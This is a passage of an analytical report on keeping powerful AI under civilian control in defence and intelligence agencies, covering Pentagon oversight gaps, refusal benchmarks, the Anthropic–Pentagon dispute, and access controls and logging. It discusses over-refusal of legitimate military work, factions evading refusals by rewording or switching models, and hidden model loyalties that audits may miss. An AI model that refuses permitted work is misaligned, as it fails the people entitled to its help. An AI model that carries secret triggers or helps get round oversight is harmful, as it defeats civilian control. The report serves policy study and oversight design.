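The NSA also accepted tighter limits than the Pentagon had. Officials explained that American law already restricts spying on Americans, so the agency gave up little by promising not to use Mythos on Americans' data. But outsiders can't easily check a promise in a classified contract. Kosiba said a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law, but humans were also responsible for compliance when the NSA broke a court's rules on phone records.

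### Three people in ten posts

Inside the Pentagon, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is responsible for both spreading AI and making sure staff use it responsibly. A 2023 memo allowed it ten posts for responsible AI, including an ethicist. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the office told GAO that only three of these posts were occupied in February 2026. The office thought it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. By April it had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI.

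The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the armed forces and defence agencies told GAO that they had problems during that time that meetings could have helped solve. The council has since resumed meeting, but without a charter that sets out who must do what or how often it should meet.

The office has also moved down the hierarchy. It used to report to the deputy defence secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael, who is one of the main advocates of adopting AI quickly. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and redefined responsible AI to include using models without supplier limits on lawful military uses.

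GAO asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the answers:

| Answer about the chosen project | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up an oversight body in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs continuously | 3 |
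| Had identified operational risks | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the department's principles for responsible AI | 4 |

GAO warned that ten projects can't represent the whole department. Officials knew of 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher, so the Pentagon lacked a complete list of what it would need to check. The Marine Corps also reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where outsiders are least likely to notice misuse.

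The survey ended in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil opened. GAO began its audit in September 2024 and published it in October 2026. In that time, the Pentagon went from scattered experiments to half a million near-daily users. An audit that careful can help correct an office's staffing, but it is far too slow to catch an unauthorised operation. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter and to address the staff shortage.

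The three people in the responsible AI office could check very few of users' requests, even if they did nothing else. Suppose that 500,000 people each make ten requests a day, and that each reviewer reads one request a minute for eight hours. Three reviewers would read 1,440 of the 5 million daily requests, or about 0.03%. If they chose requests at random, they would have a 93% chance of reading at least one from a unit that made 300 a day for 30 days. But if only one in fifty of that unit's requests looked suspicious, their chance of reading a suspicious one would be about 5%, or 16% with ten reviewers. Looking at all of one unit's requests together would help much more than reading single requests from everyone.

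Besides its responsible AI office, the Pentagon has a director of operational test and evaluation, who is supposed to find out independently whether new systems work. Hegseth cut the director's staff by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, according to War on the Rocks. Neither office exists mainly to find officers acting without permission, but a department with few people able to test a model is less likely to discover that someone has changed how the model behaves.

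The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) examines gaps in the rules on how the armed forces buy and use AI, and technology companies' growing influence on policy. Toh and Ayoub warn that adopting AI without independent oversight could leave the military with unsafe systems and infringe people's privacy. The centre counts at least $75 billion that the Pentagon has set aside for AI-driven programmes since 2016. Scharre, by contrast, thinks bureaucracy and slow purchasing hold back military AI more than ethical rules do. He supports the Pentagon's emphasis on speed, though he too wants testing to catch up.

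Britain's defence ministry has sought outside advice from an AI ethics panel with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society. The panel had met ten times when the UK Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). It helped to shape the ministry's ethical principles and advised on its 2022 AI strategy. Its record is steadier than the American council's, but advising on a strategy is very different from inspecting how a unit has recently used a model.

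### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, calls the combination of secret agencies and opaque models a "double black box". Secrecy stops outsiders from seeing what an agency does, and even people with clearance may find that the agency's own staff can't explain why a model produced a particular result. According to a review in Lawfare, Deeks expects the officials who check on agencies, including lawyers and inspectors general, to find their work increasingly hard. The review notes that others had already written about this combination. It also lists more familiar worries, such as people's tendency to defer to automated results and the difficulty of deciding who is accountable for a wrong one.

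The NSA's alert list supports part of the argument, though it was far simpler than a frontier model. But secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than opacity to detecting unauthorised operations. To find out whether anyone approved an operation, an inspector needs to see who gave the model its instructions, what data it received and who signed off on the result. Good records can show this even if nobody can explain the model's reasoning. Opacity matters more when the inspector suspects that someone has tampered with the model itself. Secrecy also keeps the public from objecting to agencies' plans for AI, and Deeks describes two cases in which such objections led agencies to change their plans.

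An incident in June showed how much a legislator may depend on an agency's account. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. That explains why Mythos was attacking the systems, but not how many it broke into. Although Warner has access to secrets that few legislators see, the public had to choose between his recollection and an anonymous official's account.

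The government may also be starting to classify some information about frontier models. Under an executive order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other agencies, which models are good enough at hacking to need special scrutiny. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. That month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published his letter about reports that the government's civilian testing centre for AI had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

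### A weakness that few people understand

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

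Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

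Keeping the details secret protects everyone who has not yet switched. It also means that a few people at two companies and in a few government agencies know about weaknesses that their overseers can't examine. This resembles what Forethought calls exclusive access, except that the advantage comes from an AI's discovery, which people could use without the model. An agency that could read messages through such a weakness could spy on a legislature without putting spyware on anyone's phone. There is no sign that anyone has used these weaknesses this way.

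The advantage may not last, since two companies found weaknesses independently and others may do the same. Both companies plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027, but governments and businesses with older systems may take longer. Until then, the NSA has reason both to help Americans close the weaknesses and to exploit them abroad. Legislators cannot tell from the companies' announcement which of these the NSA is doing, so they would have to ask the agency.

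## Would AI systems refuse to take part, and should they be able to?

An AI system receives an agency's instructions even when the agency hides its use of AI from its overseers. If the system refused to help with an unauthorised operation, it would provide some of the resistance that conscripts provided in Algiers and special forces in Seoul. Researchers have measured how often models refuse to help people take power and how well they follow the laws of war. None of these tests checks whether a model working for a defence staff would help it get around a minister.

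### Requests to take power

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *PowerBench*. They sent 768 requests to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. In 576 of the requests, the user wants to change who holds power, which they define as a person's capacity to get the outcomes they want. The other 192 are controls, such as requests for dark fiction or an account of how a scam works, that shift no power but that models often refuse for other reasons. Each request describes a situation in about a hundred words and asks for help without naming a method, so a refusal can't be an objection to the method.

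| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To remove someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To gain power by taking it from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The three kinds of power request had the same order of refusal rates in all 24 models. The models refused power grabs about 6 percentage points more often than the sum of their refusal rates for gaining power and removing power, so the combination seems to matter. But the 23.6% refusal rate was only slightly higher than the rate for control requests, which shifted nobody's power.

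Models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take power from a whole society. The controls showed no such increase, which suggests that the models were reacting to the loss of power and not simply to a bigger subject. This is the most encouraging result for civilian control, but models still gave at least some useful help with nearly 59% of the requests to take power from a society.

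The models' average refusal rates across all four kinds of request also ranged widely, from 1.3% to 35.2%, so a faction with a choice of models could pick one that rarely refuses. It could also repeat a refused request. If each attempt to get help with a society-wide power grab had an independent 41.3% chance of refusal, three attempts would all fail only about 7% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since other models are more likely to refuse a request that one model has refused, but a user who can change both the wording and the model has a considerable advantage.

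Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power request when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This could hinder a faction whose agents pass work to one another, though an agent could pose as a human. Most models also refused more often in some languages than in others, but which languages these were varied by model. Swapping the nationalities of the user and the target, one American and the other Chinese, changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

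These figures are a poor guide to what would happen inside a defence ministry. None of the eight settings was military. Models refused power requests more often in the government setting than on average, but the controls showed a similar tendency, so models may refuse more often whenever the subject is government. The researchers sent single messages and graded only the first answer, so they did not measure what a persistent user could obtain. They also switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering, and in a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning lowered refusal on average. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of a sample of 60.

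The requests also state the user's aim openly. A faction could instead split its work into requests that each look routine, which would make refusals rarer than in the test. But Martorell and colleagues left out requests involving illegal means, and models might refuse those more often.

### Tests on the laws of war

Two other tests use military material, but they examine whether models respect the rules on using force. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American guidance on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is about the limits on an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, with lower marks on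 the treatment of prisoners and on moral reasoning. Many of the models were small or already old, and a model that answers these questions correctly may still draw up an unlawful plan.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for judging whether each recommendation was lawful.

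| Model | Lawful recommendations | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Three of these models also applied the checklists, and two of those three came first and second, so the top of the ranking deserves some caution. But this overlap can't explain the gap between large and small models, which is too wide. Small models, which can run on a laptop in the field, often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Compressing a model to save memory made this worse. The share of lawful recommendations from Llama-3.2-3B fell from 31.0% to 7.5% under the heaviest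 compression tested.

Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, those that refused more also tended to give more lawful advice (the correlation is about 0.69), perhaps because large models are more capable and have also had more safety training. This doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that a model's readiness to refuse is "completely decoupled" from its respect for the law, though the claim holds for some pairs of models. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but its advice was slightly less lawful.

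The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. This pattern looks more like sensitivity to a topic than a judgment about law.

Neither test covers whether the operation was authorised, so a model with full marks on both might still help plan an unauthorised one. The laws of war restrict how armed forces fight, but each country decides who may give the order. Pakistani generals could have shown full respect for civilians at Kargil and still have started the operation without their prime minister's knowledge.

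### Deference to the wrong rules

Making a model respect every rule could go wrong, even though it might help prevent unauthorised operations, which usually break one. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) show why in *Blind Refusal*, which tests whether models distinguish rules that deserve obedience from rules that don't. They had a model write 1,290 requests from people who want help breaking a rule set by anyone from a national government to a landlord. Some rules were fair, and served as controls. In the other cases, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. In one of these, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship.

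The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families. Models failed to help in 75.4% of the 19,430 answers about breaking rules that had no good claim to obedience. This figure includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but left the user no better able to break the rule. Some requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. Excluding those requests, models still failed to help in 59.6% of cases.

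The models did distinguish to some extent between fair and bad rules, since they helped with only 4.2% of requests to break fair ones. In 57.5% of answers about bad rules, they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but they often still declined to help. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58.0% of requests to break bad rules, but it also helped with a third of requests to break fair ones.

Models were most willing to help users get around a rule when the authority had no right to make it, but even then they helped in only 32.9% of cases. This matters in a coup because people who have just seized a capital start issuing rules immediately. A model that deferred to the South Korean army's decree in December 2024 might have refused to help a member of the National Assembly find a way into the chamber, while helping an officer draft the decree or organise the roadblocks, since neither of the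 officer's tasks involves breaking a rule. Pattison and colleagues did not test requests like the officer's, so this is an inference from their results. Only 47 of their 1,290 cases involve a military command.

The same deference could sometimes restrain a faction. If an officer told a model that a programme needed the minister's approval and asked how to proceed without it, the model would probably decline, though the officer could avoid the refusal by not mentioning the minister.

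### What developers want their models to do

Some developers have published rules that directly address the abuse of power. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how its Claude models should behave. It argues, much as Forethought does, that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is among the few things Claude must never do, however good the argument for it seems.

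OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, states that people should remain in control of how AI is used. It rules out using the company's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

These rules are better suited to dealing with a coup than with a small secret programme. Openness is a useful sign of legitimacy in politics, but secrecy is routine in an intelligence agency's work, even when that work is lawful. Neither document commits a developer to giving governments the same model as the public. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. The results of *PowerBench* do not show that developers have failed to follow their own rules, since seeking a promotion or a rival's customers is usually legitimate.

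In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues propose a different standard, under which developers would build AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws even when their users order them to. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its user but willing to break the law, and they pay particular attention to agents that do government work. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

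Using the law as the standard answers one complaint about developers' own rules, that a company wrote them, because legislatures make the law and courts interpret it. This standard could also have made a difference in some past cases. Dutch army managers paid too little attention to the lawyer who said that their data analysis needed a decision by the minister. A law-following system would have declined to start until it saw the decision, and months of meetings could not have persuaded it to start without one.

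A system designed to refuse illegal orders would still need someone to tell it what the law requires and what the facts are. General Lavelle and some of President Reagan's defenders interpreted the rules in ways that suited them. A faction could give the system a legal opinion or a forged approval along with its instructions, and a leader attempting a self-coup could change the law first. A system that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use to a government, but if it gave its user the benefit of the doubt, a competent lawyer could persuade it to follow many orders it should refuse.

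### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In 2026 the question of who decides what a military AI system may do reached the courts. The facts come mostly from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 defence secretary Pete Hegseth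 ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also objected to surveillance, arguing that AI makes new kinds of it possible and that existing law was not written with them in mind. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not rule out such surveillance.

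Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said that if the company did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and banned military contractors from doing any business with it.

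Anthropic had little practical ability to veto uses of its model. Its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in a contract, and it could not see how the department used the model. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once it was in service. The government version of Claude scored the risk of each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring could not block an answer. The risk to an officer who broke the terms would have come from the Pentagon's own inspectors and lawyers, much as before.

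The best evidence of a real veto is Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Nobody running a military operation would want to depend on that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The company took no steps to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

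### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. Lin ruled on the first case on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in a message about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

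The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according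 to Whitford (2026).

The judges' findings can be reconciled, though they seem to disagree about the facts as well as the law. A developer that can't change a model in service still decides how to train the next one, and could build limits into it before delivery. Such limits would be similar to, but milder than, the secret loyalty that Forethought worries about. The Pentagon tests each new version, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, also used the phrase "black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If AI's unpredictability justifies excluding one supplier, it would seem to justify excluding any of them, unless distrust of the company makes the difference.

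Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from military work, but Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

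### Who should be able to say no?

Hegseth's complaint has a sound basis in the theory of civilian control, since nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier set its own limits, what the armed forces could do would depend partly on which company had won the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that armed forces cannot base their plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, but the argument holds whoever makes it. For example, a supplier with different politics might object to helping a minister investigate disloyal officers.

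Refusing to sell a product does not give a company command of an army, though, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A supplier's terms give it less power when the customer can go elsewhere. Anthropic had leverage while its model was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but it had much less by the autumn.

The opposing argument is that "any lawful use" leaves gaps. The phrase forbids unlawful uses, but the official using the model is the first to decide what is lawful, and on a closed network the supplier never finds out what was decided. The phrase also includes nothing about authorisation. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. If a model that refuses nothing takes over their work, that check disappears without any elected leader having decided to abolish it.

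Refusals can even strengthen a minister's authority. A model that declined to help a colonel bypass the defence secretary would protect the secretary's power to decide. The important question is who decides what a model refuses. When a company decides this privately, it gains influence that belongs to elected leaders. If a legislature wrote the refusals into law, they would be an ordinary exercise of civilian control, and "any lawful use" would no longer cover the prohibited uses. Congress could, for example, prohibit the kinds of surveillance that worried Amodei, and the Pentagon would then have no grounds to complain that a supplier was vetoing its decisions.

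A model's ability to refuse would still be an imperfect substitute for a soldier's. Soldiers in a regiment have different consciences and can see what is happening in the street. Every copy of a model has the same training, so they may all refuse to take part in a coup or all accept the same false story about it. A soldier who refuses may also tell a journalist or a judge. When a model refuses, usually only the person who asked knows, and that person can find another way to do the task.

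### When refusal puts troops at risk

For people who build AI for armed forces, the more immediate worry is that a model will refuse legitimate work. Johns and colleagues count every refusal in their test as a failure, because each question has a lawful answer. They found few refusals, but some were to questions a soldier may urgently need answered, about when troops may fire or how they must treat detainees. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off filters meant for civilian users. A civilian agency had a similar problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged a more suitable version.

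Because almost all requests are legitimate, even a low rate of mistaken refusals would block many of them. Suppose a military platform receives 5 million requests a day, one in 100,000 serves an unauthorised operation, and the model refuses 40% of those. It would stop 20 harmful requests a day. If it also refused 1% of legitimate requests, it would turn away about 50,000, or 2,500 for every harmful request it stopped. Commanders would soon ask, with good reason, for a model that doesn't refuse.

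Narrower refusals would block far fewer legitimate requests. If the model mistakenly refused only one legitimate request in 10,000, mistaken refusals would fall to about 500 a day, or 25 for every harmful request. Developers could confine refusals to a short list of acts that soldiers under fire never need to ask about, such as helping to detain legislators or to conceal an operation from a court. The armed forces could test a model against that list before relying on it, which would reduce the risk of a surprise during an operation. They would also need to decide in advance what happens when a lawful order resembles something on the list, since police sometimes have grounds to arrest a legislator.

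None of this helps against a user who controls the model, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove most of its refusals. An agency running an open-weight model on its own computers can choose which refusals to keep, while an officer with an account on a shared platform has to accept the ones someone else chose.

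## How could access to powerful AI inside a government be controlled?

A model's refusals give little protection against an agency that holds its weights, so control depends heavily on who inside a government can obtain a powerful model and who finds out what they do with it. The United States faced a similar problem in the early 1960s. It had spread thousands of nuclear weapons among units in Europe, and its leaders could not rule out that someone would use one without their order.

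### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code from higher authority. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). American officials wanted to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Kennedy also wondered whether American control of the weapons assigned to allies met legal requirements. He stopped sending more of those weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way.

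A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks a step needed to arm it. The troops who guard and maintain the weapon receive the code only with an order to use the weapon. Later versions disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any one device could make weapons both safer and quicker to use. The locks were first called "prescribed action links", and officials chose the milder word "permissive" partly to make them more acceptable to the armed forces.

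Nuclear weapons should always work when the lawful authority orders their use, and never otherwise. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver calls the tension between these two requirements the always/never dilemma. Under assertive control, civilians keep the power to use the weapons and accept that a weapon may be useless if an attack cuts off communications. Under delegative control, they leave officers more freedom and accept a higher risk of unauthorised use. A permissive action link, a lock that needs a code to open, is a form of assertive control. American missile submarines went without such locks throughout the Cold War because a code might never reach them after an attack on Washington. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several crew members to cooperate.

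A lock also depends on who sets its code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary when the locks were ordered, was shocked when he found out. If Blair is right, officers who disliked a civilian safeguard defeated it through their choice of code. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows only that officials put off a decision on these locks in August 1963 to wait for a feasibility report.

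### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a warhead, an AI model can be copied by anyone who can read its files. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays in place. Restricting access to one copy does not restrict access to the others.

Engineers can make a copied model harder to use by encrypting its weights so that only particular chips can unlock them. This is the closest equivalent to a permissive action link. But people with accounts on the approved computers can still misuse the model, and if an unencrypted copy leaks, no government can be sure of getting it back.

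Defence staff use AI all day, so a minister could not approve each request, whereas a president expects never to release a nuclear code. Misuse of AI is also harder to recognise than the use of a nuclear weapon, which is always grave, because the same model can write both a duty roster and a misleading briefing for the minister. Access controls for AI therefore have to cover people, computers and records as well as the model.

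### Roles, keys and records

The simplest control is role-based access, which gives each person only the models and data that their job requires. A supply officer might have a general assistant, while a member of a cyber team could use a model that writes attack software, but only against assigned networks. This makes it harder for a few officials to run a secret programme with AI, but it does little to stop people from misusing powers that belong to their job, as General Lavelle did. A commander who controls appointments could also give the important roles to friends, so someone outside the command should approve changes to those roles.

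Some work requires a model without the usual safeguards. A team that tests military networks, for example, can't use a model that refuses to write attack software. Forethought wants AI companies to protect such models so well that even their senior executives cannot get unauthorised access. A government could apply the same principle to generals and ministers by requiring several people from different organisations to agree before anyone can use an unrestricted model.

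Choosing the number of keyholders raises the always/never dilemma again. Suppose each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of being willing to help a faction, and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable when a lawful request arrives.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a faction has enough keyholders | Chance that too few can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
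| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keyholders is better on both counts than relying on one person. The figures are invented, and they depend on the keyholders being independent. Five officers who owe their careers to the same general would offer little more protection than one.

Records kept outside the chain of command would help investigators establish who approved what. Nobody could show this for the CIA's toxin or Lavelle's raids, which made both so hard to investigate. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that the state log which model and version staff used, what they asked, which rules the request triggered, what people changed and what happened afterwards. The paper is concerned with suppliers that have too much power, so it only requires the state to hold the logs. To guard against a faction inside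 the state, the logs would have to be out of reach of the unit and its commanders, such as with an inspector who reports to the legislature.

A central store of every secret request would be a tempting target for foreign spies. The agency could instead keep the full logs and send the inspector only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the log that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The inspector could then detect tampering without holding the secrets, but would still need the right to see the full logs during an investigation.

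### Suppliers, weapons, audits and overseers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, which would make it harder to corrupt a shared AI adviser or exploit a common flaw. To make this work, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* suggests that the state own software that converts every model's answers into a common format. Staff could then replace one model with another, and continue in a reduced mode if no model was available.

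If a government uses several models, a faction could look for the one that refuses least. The paper proposes putting the most important limits in the state's own software, so that they apply whichever model someone chooses. That reduces the influence of suppliers, but a faction that controlled the office running the software could loosen the limits on every model at once.

Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This applies counterbalancing to machines and is meant for a future in which robots have replaced many soldiers. Deciding how much is enough is difficult. To keep every commander below the 10% of armed robots that Davidson thought might be enough, a country could give 20 commanders 5% each, but any two of them would together command 10%. The country would also have to account for the people who can update or switch off the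 robots, since they could disable a rival force without commanding any robots themselves.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a defence bill for 2027 that would create a single command for robots and autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The new command would prepare and train the forces but employ them through other commands, so it would concentrate control less than it sounds. Even so, because it would set doctrine and training for every autonomous unit, it would know a great deal about how to stop them.

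To find secret loyalties, Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the model, and several independent groups to try to make the model misbehave. Testing alone can easily miss a hidden trigger. If a model misbehaved on one request in 10 million, a million random tests would have only about a 10% chance of finding the fault, and an unusual trigger phrase could make the misbehavior far rarer. Auditors have a better chance if they can see how the model was trained, but they may not get that information for a closed commercial model. They would also have to repeat the audit after each update.

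Finally, legislatures and inspectors could have AI tools as capable as those of the agencies they oversee. Forethought proposes sharing capabilities among several independent groups and building technical expertise in the legislature, so that no small group has exclusive access. The overseers would also need classified data and computers that the agency cannot monitor, because the CIA searched Senate investigators' files when they worked on a network it ran. They would not need every capability, since a committee can question a cyber operation without having a model that could repeat it, and keeping fewer copies of such a model reduces the risk of theft.

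### An invented request

Suppose a 12-person military cyber unit asks for a frontier model that will write attack software without refusing. The unit says it needs the model for 30 days to look for weaknesses in a hostile country's military networks. The unit, its country and the rules it faces are invented.

To get approval to use the model, the commander names the users, the target networks and the end date, and three of five keyholders must agree. The five come from the defence ministry's civilian staff, the military operations staff, the government's legal service, an institute that tests models, and an inspectorate that answers to parliament. They also check with the minister's office that the minister has approved the operation, since permission to use a model does not include permission to attack anyone. But they know much less about the target than the commander does. A commander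 with a second purpose could describe a genuine operation accurately without mentioning that purpose, or ask for more targets than the operation requires.

To limit how a unit uses a model, a separate organisation can run it on its own computers, so the unit never receives the weights. Each user signs in individually, and the system blocks connections to any network not on an approved list. The commander therefore can't simply use the model to attack parliament's computers. But users can remember or write down what they learn. If the model finds a flaw in an email program that parliament also uses, someone could exploit it later with ordinary tools.

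**Logging.** The host immediately sends a copy of each request and answer to the inspectorate, where the commander cannot delete it. If the copies stop arriving, the host suspends the model. However, plotters may keep the most revealing parts of a plan out of these records by discussing them in person or using a weaker model elsewhere.

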